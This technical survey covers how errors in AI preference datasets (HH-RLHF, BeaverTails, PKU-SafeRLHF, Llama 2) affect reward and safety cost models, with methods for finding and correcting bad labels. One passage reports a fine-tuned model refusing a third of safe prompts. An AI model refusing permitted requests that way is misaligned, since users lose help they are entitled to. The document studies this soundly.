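Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) relabelled another sample of Anthropic's data in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. They describe a conversation in which a user plans to rob a neighbour's house and asks whether to go late at night. The preferred response warns that the neighbours might notice and suggests going when they are away. The rejected response says it could work if the user keeps very quiet. Both responses are unsafe, although an annotator could defend choosing either one.

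A reward model can still learn from this pair, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. But a developer who labels every winner "safe" and every loser "unsafe" mislabels the harmful winners. If all the losers and 43.7% of the winners are harmful, then 437 of every 1,437 harmful responses, or 30%, are labeled "safe". These wrong labels fall mostly on the milder harms, since the milder response usually wins. A classifier trained on them would let moderately harmful responses through and flag only the worst.

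Even when the pairs are used only as comparisons, training raises the reward model's score for misunderstanding a request whenever a response that misunderstands beats one that complies. The model can predict the workers' choices well and still score "I don't understand" as highly as a thoughtful refusal. Pairs in which a thoughtful refusal beats a failed answer would correct this, but they can make up at most 11.8% of the data.

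Some comparisons were also close to arbitrary because the original workers had no way to record that both responses were bad. Yeh and colleagues gave their annotators that option. Where the annotators agreed that both responses were bad, the researchers attributed 39% of the problems to harmful suggestions in both and 36% to false or irrelevant content in both. Anthropic's researchers dropped pairs with the weakest preference rating, which probably removed some, but not all, of these comparisons.

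Anthropic's researchers asked only for comparisons, as Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge, so a harmful response that beat a worse one has the correct label. The 43.7% is therefore not a rate of mislabelling. The audit categorised only the winning responses, so its figures give no error rate for the comparisons.

Many developers first fine-tune a chat model to imitate the winning responses, which treats every winner as a good example, not just the better of two. Chehbouni and colleagues did this with three older language models, then trained them further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One of the three, GPT-2 large, refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe test prompts after training on helpfulness pairs alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts and 34% of the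 safe ones.

The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of this model's outputs, up from 0.1%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the responses they counted were probably failures to understand. Because the models had also learned to imitate the preferred responses, the experiment doesn't show what a reward model would learn from the comparisons alone.

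The audit also helps explain why the reward models scored higher on the HHH evaluation than on the crowdworkers' pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues read the evaluation's 58 harmlessness items and judged 62% acceptable and 12% harmful, so the choice was between a bad response and a worse one much less often than in the crowdworkers' pairs.

### Finding doubtful labels without new annotators

Rereading is slow and brings in the readers' own standards. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for bad labels with reward models instead. They trained ten models on the same Anthropic pairs, in a different random order each time. For every pair, each model then gave a score gap:

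gap = r_win − r_lose

A negative gap means that the model prefers the labelled loser. Wang and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten gaps, and give three examples:

| Request | Labelled winner | Labelled loser | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | "That's a tough one." | a paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | asks what kind of running | asks what kind of program | 0.003 | 0.22 |
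| A singer's home address | refuses | gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The standard deviation is informative only alongside the mean. In the first example, the mean is almost eight standard deviations below zero, so the models all score the rejected response higher and differ only in the size of the gap. In the second, the standard deviation is about 80 times the mean, so the order of the training data could determine which response a model scores higher. Across the dataset, the models' gaps varied most for pairs with very high or very low means. A large standard deviation therefore doesn't identify a mislabelled pair, and the researchers sorted pairs by the mean.

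The ten models jointly got about 25% of the training pairs wrong (a negative mean gap), even though all ten had trained on them. This may be because the models are weak, so the figure is not yet an estimate of label noise.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4 relabel the held-out validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest mean gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest. The lowest group is therefore probably mostly mislabelled pairs, and the middle group mostly near-ties. However, GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases. If both favour long answers, they will agree even where a worker rightly chose a short one.

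The researchers also divided the training data into tenths by mean gap and trained a new reward model on each. The two lowest tenths produced models with validation accuracy below 50%, and the next two produced models at about 50%. The other six produced useful models, though the highest tenth did not produce the best one. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, training on those pairs worked about as well as training on ordinary data.

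This result is weaker evidence of mislabelling than it looks. The ranking puts the pairs whose labels most contradict the pattern in the rest of the data into the lowest tenths. Flipping those labels restores the pattern, whether or not a careful judge would have flipped them.

### Flipping, softening or removing the labels

Softening a label means training the model towards a probability instead of a certain winner. Let q be the probability that the model gives the labelled winner, and α the weight placed on the other response. The loss becomes

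−[(1 − α) log q + α log(1 − q)]

This is the ordinary loss when α = 0, flips the label when α = 1, and pushes the two scores together when α = 0.5. The later version of this work, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), sets the winner's target probability to the sigmoid of the mean gap. This gives 0.003, 0.50 and 0.9999 for the three examples, so the first label is almost completely reversed and the second has almost no influence on which response scores higher.

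Wang and colleagues tested these changes on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. With ordinary training, validation accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, while it stayed stable with flipped or softened labels. Ordinary training reached the higher peak on the original validation labels, but not on GPT-4's labels, and the researchers concluded that the extra accuracy came from fitting noise. If they are right, the errors must follow a pattern, because no model can predict random errors in pairs it has never seen. Another possible explanation is that the workers had different preferences from GPT-4.

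The researchers then used the reward models to train chat models. A version of GPT-4 compared their responses with those from ordinary training on 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpfulness prompts. With the lowest 10% of labels flipped, the chat model won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on harmful prompts, but won 20 and lost 20 on helpfulness prompts. With softened labels, it did slightly better, winning 69 and losing 7 on harmful prompts and winning 24 and losing 16 on helpfulness prompts. The benefit was mainly in harmlessness, which fits the audit's evidence of poor choices in the red-teaming data.

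Flipping did worse in a later comparison. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each cleaned dataset with DPO and had a separate reward model score its responses. These are some of the average scores for Anthropic's data:

| Treatment | Average score |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 |
| Flip the pairs with the lowest mean gaps | 5.25 |
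| Remove the pairs with the lowest mean gaps | 6.33 |
| Flip labels that most of six outside reward models reject | 7.01 |
| Remove pairs whose labels most of the six reject | 7.29 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts chosen for diversity, ignoring the labels | 6.77 |

For the two methods based on mean gaps, Yeh and Li tried cleaning 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. Flipping still did worse than no cleaning, probably in part because when both responses are bad, neither should be preferred, so removing the pair makes more sense than flipping it. The evaluation may favour the six outside reward models, because another reward model did the scoring and may rate responses similarly.

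Choosing 6,000 diverse prompts without checking any labels worked better than both mean-gap methods. An improvement after cleaning therefore does not prove that the removed labels were wrong.

### What happens when researchers add random errors

Another approach is to add labeling errors deliberately and measure how much accuracy falls. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin did this with four datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS's set of user votes on chatbot responses, and SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for harm and help. They flipped each label with a fixed probability, regardless of its content, and trained reward models on the altered data. The table gives the share of peak accuracy that remained with 30% of labels flipped.

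| Reward model built from | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen, Sharma and Qin report that accuracy was largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. On RewardBench, a separate test for reward models, scores for chat and safety stayed stable until 40%. At 50%, the labels would carry no information, so accuracy would fall to chance.

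These percentages of peak accuracy make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing gets half of all pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy on HH-RLHF was 70%, guessing would retain 71% of it. Llama 2's 78.9% would then mean an accuracy of 55%, which keeps only a quarter of its original 20-point lead over guessing. Llama 2 Chat's 92.7% would mean an accuracy of 65%, which keeps three quarters of that lead. Llama 2 Chat had an advantage because Meta had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

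Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If annotators would choose Response A with probability q, and each label then flips with probability ε, the recorded labels favour A with probability

q′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

Random label flips don't change which response in a pair wins more often, as long as the flip rate ε is below 0.5. For example, if response A wins 69% of the time, the score gap is 0.8. After 30% of labels are flipped at random, A wins 58% of the time, and the gap that best fits the labels is 0.3. With enough data, a reward model would still rank A first, but with less confidence.

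Flipping labels increases the amount of data needed. With 30% of labels flipped, every majority's lead shrinks to 40% of its former size, so identifying the response the majority prefers takes at least 1/0.4², or about six, times as many labels. A dataset can tolerate this if it has many more pairs than models need, as HH-RLHF does. SafeRLHF has a smaller surplus, since models need at least half of it to reach 95% of their full accuracy. Performance on HH-RLHF still drops more than this simple calculation suggests, especially for Llama 2.

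One reason may be that HH-RLHF's labels were already noisy. As Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets. They suggest that the original HH-RLHF labels contained more errors. Many pairs of responses close in quality would have the same effect, even if nobody had mislabelled them.

The paper's other two comparisons, of dataset size and information content, also suggest that more labels are not always better. On RewardBench's safety questions, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF trained a better model than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. To test information content, the researchers compared training on pairs whose two responses were less similar with training on a random sample of the same size. The less similar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger models.

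A reward model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful for training a chat model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 10% more flipped labels could cut a chat model's win rate by 30%. Smaller score gaps may be part of the reason, since they give the chat model a weaker signal about which responses to prefer.

### Why errors with a pattern do more damage

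Systematic errors depend on what a response contains. Imagine two datasets in which careful judges would agree on every winner. In the first, annotators flip a random 30% of labels. In the second, they make no mistakes on 90% of pairs. In the other 10%, the worse response sounds more confident, and they choose it 70% of the time. With unlimited training data, a classifier that learned to predict the annotators as well as possible would get these results:

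| Errors | Wrong labels | Accuracy on the annotators' test labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Systematic | 7% | 97% | 90% |

The second dataset has far fewer errors but produces a worse classifier. The test score does not reflect this problem, as with any bias that annotators share.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) used language models to write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertive wording skewed how often annotators noticed factual errors. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

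Xu and colleagues try to correct for errors that depend on the item by giving each pair its own flip probability. They replace the fixed ε in the formula above with ε_x, which a small logistic model predicts from three kinds of information about the pair:

- the average length of the responses and the difference between their lengths
- how probable the language model finds each response, since improbable text may be harder to read
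- the reward scores implied by the model, and the gap between them

The estimated flip probability determines how much the pair affects training. Ordinary training changes the scores in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the model's probability for the labelled winner. Xu and colleagues multiply this by

(1 − 2ε_x)q / [(1 − 2ε_x)q + ε_x]

For a pair with q = 0.69, the ordinary value is 0.31. It falls to 0.21 if ε_x is 0.2 and to zero if ε_x is 0.5. If ε_x is 0.8, the value is −0.33, so training moves towards the response labelled as the loser. The method therefore softens, ignores or flips a label depending on the estimate of ε_x.

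The two models have to be trained together. Xu and colleagues train the language model first, because earlier work found that neural networks learn general patterns before they fit noise. They then fit the flip probabilities and alternate between updating the two models. They prove that training on the flipped labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges if the preference model is correct. Neither proof covers the case where both models start out wrong in the same way.

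The method also can't learn that people choose the longer response too often. All its inputs stay the same if the two responses swap places. For example, they include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer. The method can therefore learn that people make more mistakes when lengths differ widely, but not that this mistake is more likely when the shorter response is better.

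*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating how reliable each annotator is and using those estimates to infer the correct labels. This could separate careless workers from careful ones, but a bias they all share would still look like agreement. The method would also have few judgments to compare in Anthropic's dataset, because only one worker judged each pair.

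## BeaverTails: separate labels for help and harm

Anthropic's red-teaming pairs don't show whether the winning response was safe. BeaverTails, which a team at Peking University released in 2023, includes this information because its annotators marked each response safe or unsafe before they compared any. Ji and colleagues took the opening questions of red-teaming conversations from an Anthropic dataset and one other source. They sampled several responses to each question from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with enough randomness to make the responses differ.

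### Fourteen checks, then two rankings

In the first stage, a worker reads a question and its answer together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. The answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. An answer to a harmful question can be safe if it removes the risk. Factual errors matter only if they concern safety, law or morality. Under the guidelines, a false account of a foreign election is safe, but an answer that says drink-driving is illegal and then advises driving slowly is not.

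In the second stage, workers see several responses to one prompt, with their safety labels attached, and rank them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must rank above every unsafe one. Among the safe responses, one that offers advice or explains the law ranks above a bare refusal. For helpfulness, the guidelines tell workers to judge only whether the response gives the user what they wanted, ignoring law, morality and correctness.

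In the earlier example of a request to make methamphetamine, a complete recipe ranks first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness, and the reverse is true of a refusal that points to addiction treatment. The two rankings are not always opposites, since a detailed refusal can rank above a bare "no" on both.

At first, workers judged safety and ranked the responses in a single stage. Researchers and workers disagreed about how much a response's correctness should affect its harmlessness, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Splitting the task raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

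Separating help from harm also made workers agree more with one another. In *Safe RLHF*, a companion paper on training chat models with such labels, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers judge the same kind of responses either on helpfulness and safety separately or by one overall preference. Workers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, but on only 61.65% of overall preferences.

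### The loss of the cost model

Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. Each was a 7-billion-parameter language model with a linear head. The reward model used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The cost model has two jobs. It must give the more harmful response the higher cost, and it must put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Let c_more and c_less be the costs of the more and less harmful response, and let s be +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for one with a safe label. For one pair, the loss in the form that Dai and colleagues give is

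cost loss = −log sigmoid(c_more − c_less) − log sigmoid(s_more × c_more) − log sigmoid(s_less × c_less)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the more harmful response as the "winner". The other two push each cost toward the sign that matches its safety label. For an unsafe response, the term is −log sigmoid(c), which shrinks as the cost c rises. For a safe one, it is −log sigmoid(−c), which shrinks as the cost falls. These two terms are the binary cross-entropy loss in another notation. Dai and colleagues also interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary response that has a cost of zero, on the border between safe and unsafe.

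In the earlier question about the neighbour's wireless network, Response A gives instructions (unsafe) and Response B refuses (safe). The table shows the loss for two sets of costs that differ only by a shift of 1.25.

| Part of the loss | A at 2.0, B at 0.5 | A at 0.75, B at −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking term | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sign term for A (unsafe) | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Sign term for B (safe) | 0.97 | 0.39 |
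| Total | 1.30 | 0.98 |

The ranking term is the same in both columns, so the second set does better only on the sign terms, because it puts the refusal on the safe side of zero.

When both responses are safe, the ranking term raises the cost of the slightly worse one, while its sign term lowers it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the ranking term can outweigh the sign term, because a prompt with k responses has only k safety labels but k(k − 1)/2 pairs. In the five-response example they construct, which has 5 labels and 10 comparisons, a safe response ends up with a positive cost.

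The objection depends on how often the loss counts each label. In Dai and colleagues' formula, each comparison adds a sign term for both responses' labels, so the number of sign terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The sign terms and the comparisons are also compatible, since costs of −9, −6 and −3 for three safe responses satisfy both almost perfectly. Problems arise when something keeps the costs close together, such as a short training run, a penalty on large scores or rankings that contradict one another.

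Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that it can't realistically be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this response unsafe. The ranking term may not be the cause, since a classifier trained only on absolute labels can also learn to react to alarming words.

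The evidence conflicts on whether rankings of harm are worth collecting. Ji and colleagues trained one chat model with the cost model and others with a substitute built from 14 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each category of harm. GPT-4 rated the first chat model more harmless than the original Alpaca in 82.57% of comparisons. With the substitute, the figure was 64.50% when the cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities and 59.07% when it was their average. Pandit and colleagues dropped the rankings, trained on absolute labels alone, and report that people preferred their chat model in about 60% of comparisons. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the rankings, because the 14-classifier substitute differed from the cost model in more than its labels, and Pandit and colleagues also changed the method of training the chat model.

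### Easy to classify, hard to rank

The table shows the accuracy of the BeaverTails models next to the agreement between workers. The last column is the simple noise ceiling, which assumes that all items are equally hard.

| Judgement | Test accuracy | Agreement | Kappa | Simple ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful of two | 78.13% | 62.39% | 0.25 | 75% |
| Safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 81.68% | 0.63 | 90% |
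| Less harmful of two | 74.37% | 60.91% | 0.22 | 73% |

In BeaverTails, judging whether a response is harmful is easy, but ranking two responses by harm is about as hard as ranking them by helpfulness. This is true for models and for people, as workers agreed far more often about whether a response was safe than about which of two was safer. Anthropic's researchers had argued that harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness, but in BeaverTails this holds only for yes-or-no judgments.

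When one response in a pair is safe and the other unsafe, the safety labels determine their order. The cost model predicts the correct sign for 95.62% of responses, so if its errors are spread evenly, it gets both signs right, and therefore the order, in at least 91% of these mixed pairs. Its overall ranking accuracy is only 74.37%, so it must do much worse on pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses.

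How much worse depends on the share of mixed pairs, which the paper does not give. If the labels of two responses to the same prompt were independent, 49% of pairs would be mixed, and accuracy on the rest could be at most 58%. Responses to the same prompt probably tend to share a label, which would make mixed pairs rarer. If 22% were mixed, accuracy on the rest could be up to 70%. The cost model can tell a harmful response from a harmless one, but is much less reliable at telling which of two harmful responses is worse.

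### Why the accuracies exceed their ceilings

All three accuracies are above the simple ceiling, which is the highest ceiling the agreement rate allows. For harmlessness rankings, the excess is 1 point and could be chance, because a test set of about 3,000 pairs (a tenth of the 30,144) gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The excesses for helpfulness (3 points) and for the safety label (6 points) are too large to be chance.

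The agreement rates used as ceilings in the table come from a release of BeaverTails that the models were not tested on. Ji and colleagues state that they trained the models on the smaller of the two releases, which has about 30,000 responses, each labelled by only one worker. They state that the agreement rates come from the larger release, which has about 334,000 labels, an average of 3.34 per response.

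Dai and colleagues report agreement rates that fit these accuracies better. Their first-round models have the same accuracies as the BeaverTails models for helpfulness and the safety label, and 74.47% instead of 74.37% for harmlessness rankings. They are apparently the same models, although the two papers name different starting points for training. The agreement rates for that round, 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for "safety", imply ceilings of about 81% for helpfulness and, if "safety" refers to the rankings, 79% for harmlessness. Both ranking accuracies are below these ceilings. Dai and colleagues report no agreement rate for the safe-or-unsafe label in that round, so the 95.62% accuracy on that label remains unexplained.

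Staff review explains part of this excess. The annotation company's quality team inspected the batches, and then the researchers checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. Such review brings the workers closer to one standard, which makes their labels easier to predict. The paper describes the procedure but does not measure its effect on the labels. The review also seems too weak to explain the whole excess. If the accepted labels matched the researchers' judgement about 90% of the time, a classifier that had learned the researchers' standard perfectly would score about 90%. To reach 95.62%, it would also have to predict where the workers departed from that standard.

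The rule that safe responses outrank unsafe ones makes the order of many pairs predictable, but it could help explain the excess only if it decided more pairs in the smaller release than in the larger one. The rule concerns only the harmlessness rankings, and at a fixed agreement rate, a mix of easy and hard pairs lowers the ceiling. If workers were certain to agree on 10% of pairs, for example, the ceiling would fall from 73% to 71%. The agreement rate also limits how many pairs the rule can have decided in the larger release. If all workers ranked under the same safety labels, at most 22% of pairs had one safe and one unsafe response, and even that share would require workers to have guessed on all the other pairs.

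Prompts shared between the training and test sets would fit the pattern best. Ji and colleagues report a 9:1 split between training and test data but not whether they kept all the responses to a prompt in the same set. The smaller release has about four pairs per prompt. Suppose a prompt has responses A, B and C, and the pair A–B is in the test set. If the researchers split the data pair by pair, A–C and B–C each had a 90% chance of being in the training set, where the cost model would be trained on the safety labels of A and B. It could then predict most test labels correctly because it had memorized them.

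Leakage would help less with rankings, because the training data determines the order of A and B only when it includes the comparisons of both with C and C ranks between them. That would happen for about 27% of test pairs. Leakage would therefore inflate accuracy most for the safety label, which is where the excess is largest. The paper gives no way to check this explanation, but retraining with a split by prompt would test it.

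Dai and colleagues repeated the process two more times. In each round, they collected responses from the latest chat model, had workers label them, and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to draw harmful responses from the current chat model. The last column shows results for models they trained and tested on an even mix of data from all three rounds.

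| Judgement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful of two | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Less harmful of two | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

After the first round, accuracy on the safety label fell by about ten points, while accuracy on the rankings hardly changed. If the researchers split the data the same way each time, shared prompts can't fully explain the 95.62%. The responses had also changed. Workers judged about 53% of the original Alpaca's responses to an evaluation set to be harmful, compared with 2% for the chat model after three rounds. The harmful responses that remain after such training are probably less blatant, and so harder to classify.

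Other judges also match the BeaverTails safety labels less closely. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails responses they labelled. In *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 matched 78% of the dataset's labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes changed verdicts on BeaverTails partly to borderline cases and partly to differences between the dataset's harm categories and those of other safety policies. A model that matches 95.62% of the labels has therefore either learned how the BeaverTails team applies its categories or been trained on some of the test labels. About 85% is a safer estimate of how well a cost model of this size recognises unsafe responses, and classification accuracy would still be 15 points higher than ranking accuracy in the models for all rounds.

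### PKU-SafeRLHF: degrees of harm

A single safe-or-unsafe label treats an insult and a plan for a terrorist attack alike. The same research group addressed this in a larger dataset with 265,000 labelled responses to 44,600 prompts. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, expanded the list of harms from 14 categories to 19 and added three levels of severity:

- Minor harm has a slight or brief effect, and people can deal with it themselves.
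- Moderate harm can injure or even kill individuals and calls for the authorities or professionals.
- Severe harm strikes whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

For theft of personal data, the scale runs from giving away a friend's phone number to a breach that exposes millions of records. The ranking instructions also changed to put accuracy first. BeaverTails had told workers to ignore accuracy when they judged helpfulness.

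GPT-4 recommended labels for each response and explained them, and human workers then decided which labels to assign. GPT-4 also inspected a fifth of the finished labels before human inspectors checked a sample. The agreement rates in the paper range from 82.3% between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers to 88.2% between project managers and researchers. These are higher than most of the BeaverTails figures, but the judgements were not independent, because the workers had seen GPT-4's recommendations.

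The team trained a classifier on these labels, with the following results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 93% accuracy, F1 of 0.93 |
| Severity level | 85% accuracy |
| Minor harm | F1 of 0.49 |
| Moderate harm | F1 of 0.81 |
| Severe harm | F1 of 0.67 |
| Exact set of harm categories | 71.3% accuracy |

The 93% may again exceed its ceiling. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time. If that figure is for the safety label and both groups were equally reliable, the ceiling is about 91%. GPT-4's recommendations are a likely reason, since one language model's judgments should be more consistent than those of 28 people and easier for another model to learn.

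Accuracy falls as the classifier has to make finer distinctions, much as it did between classifying and ranking in BeaverTails. The classifier found fewer than half of the minor harms, and only about half of the responses it classified as minor had that label. Minor harms are close to safe responses, so a small difference in judgement changes the label. They also made up only about 3% of test items, judging by the classifier's precision, recall and false-alarm rate for minor harm, so it probably had few examples to learn from. The category score is low partly because the categories overlap. For instance, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and a response that involves both counts as an error if the classifier names only one.

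Workers ranked responses as well as labeling their severity. They had to say which of two responses was safer even when both had the same severity level, unless the texts were nearly identical. The team trained a new cost model on these data and compared its scores with safety grades from human annotators, who counted a grade of 3 or lower as unsafe. The average cost crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, so the model's boundary between safe and unsafe was close to the annotators' boundary.

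## Llama 2: accuracy depends on how different the two responses are

The BeaverTails figures imply that its cost model did badly on pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses, but the team did not publish accuracies for those pairs. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies on such pairs for the safety reward model Meta used to train Llama 2 Chat. It also reports accuracy by how strongly annotators preferred the winning response. The safety model's accuracy ranged from 94% on pairs with the strongest preference to 55% on pairs with the weakest.

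### Two models and their data

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different versions of the chat model. They rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure", with no option for a tie. For helpfulness, they judged how well each response met the request. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour and picked the safer response under written guidelines. They produced 1.4 million pairs in 14 weekly batches, more than eight times as many as Anthropic released.

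The safety annotators also labelled the responses safe or unsafe. In 18% of the safety pairs the chosen response was safe and the other unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out any pair in which annotators had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because the researchers believed people would prefer the safer response.

Touvron and colleagues trained separate models because they expected the two attributes to conflict, as happened in Anthropic's mixture experiments. They did not test this choice, since they report no accuracy for a single model trained on all the data.

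Both models trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety pairs. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness pairs, plus samples of its safety pairs and of public preference data in equal parts. The safety model used all of Meta's safety pairs and Anthropic's red-teaming pairs, with helpfulness pairs making up 10% of the mixture. That 10% was especially useful on pairs where both responses were safe. There the model has to choose on other grounds, such as how well a response explains the danger or what it offers instead, and helpfulness pairs probably teach it to judge these.

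Both reward models started from a chat model, so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they scored. A reward model with less knowledge might give higher scores to invented facts. The researchers trained for one pass through the data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

### The margin in the loss

Meta added the strength of each preference to the Bradley-Terry loss as a margin m:

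loss = −log sigmoid(r_win − r_lose − m)

The margin changes only how far ahead the preferred response should score. It is larger for stronger preferences and zero for near-ties, which annotators graded "negligibly better / unsure". If the preferred response leads by 0.8, a margin of 3 lowers the sigmoid from 0.69 to 0.10 and raises the loss from 0.37 to 2.31, so training pushes the scores apart about three times as hard.

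The researchers compared two sets of margins for the helpfulness model:

| Margins, from strongest grade to weakest | "Significantly better" pairs | Near-ties | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Adding the margin to the loss raised overall accuracy by about half a point. Meta held out 1,000 test pairs from each batch, so a test set had at most about 14,000 pairs, and the margin of error on a single accuracy is at least 0.8 points. The comparison between models is somewhat more precise than that because they were tested on the same pairs. The margin in the loss also pushed scores towards the two extremes, which may cause problems later because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

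Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improvement shrank as the data grew. Preference strength may therefore help more in small datasets. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed margins with thresholds between grades, and the model learns these thresholds from the data. They trained three language models on each of two Nvidia datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best method had a higher average score than the margin loss in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. In one setting with fewer than 9,000 training pairs, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

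### How near-ties pull down the average

The table gives the accuracy of both final models on both of Meta's test sets.

| Model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Near-ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness | safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
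| Safety | helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

The models do little better than guessing on near-ties, so their average accuracy depends heavily on how many near-ties the test contains. At the accuracies in the table, the safety model would score 76.4% on a test of 1,000 safety pairs with 100 near-ties and 300 pairs of each of the other three grades. If half of the clearer pairs were replaced with near-ties, leaving 550 near-ties and 150 pairs of each other grade, it would score 65.9%.

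Accuracy varies by similar amounts across real test sets. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness pairs, 72.0% on Anthropic's and 80.0% on a public dataset from Stanford. Anthropic had removed many near-ties from its pairs, so the 63.2% score does not mean that Meta's model was worse than Anthropic's.

The safety model's accuracy also varied by type of pair. It was 94.3% when only the rejected response was unsafe, 56.9% when both responses were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. The last two types make up 82% of the safety data, which is why the average is so low. The 94.3% is somewhat inflated because Meta had removed the pairs in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe.

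The share of near-ties rose sharply over the 14 batches, because the chat model improved and more often gave two good responses. A reward model could therefore get better while its average accuracy on new pairs fell. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model, though this probably becomes less true as its responses grow more alike.

Larger models and more data both raised accuracy, and the gains had not levelled off when data collection ended. Each week's data came from newer chat models, so later batches also made the training responses more like those in the later test pairs. The effect of this closer match is hard to separate from the effects of model size and data quantity.

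### Whether the pattern still holds

The Llama 2 reward models are obsolete, but newer work also finds that accuracy rises with the gap between responses. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for responses to questions about images, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's accuracy on harmlessness was 92.6% for pairs at least two points apart and 98.2% for pairs at least four points apart. For helpfulness, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 98.2%. These figures are much higher than Meta's, probably because they exclude the closest pairs and the labels come from a language model.

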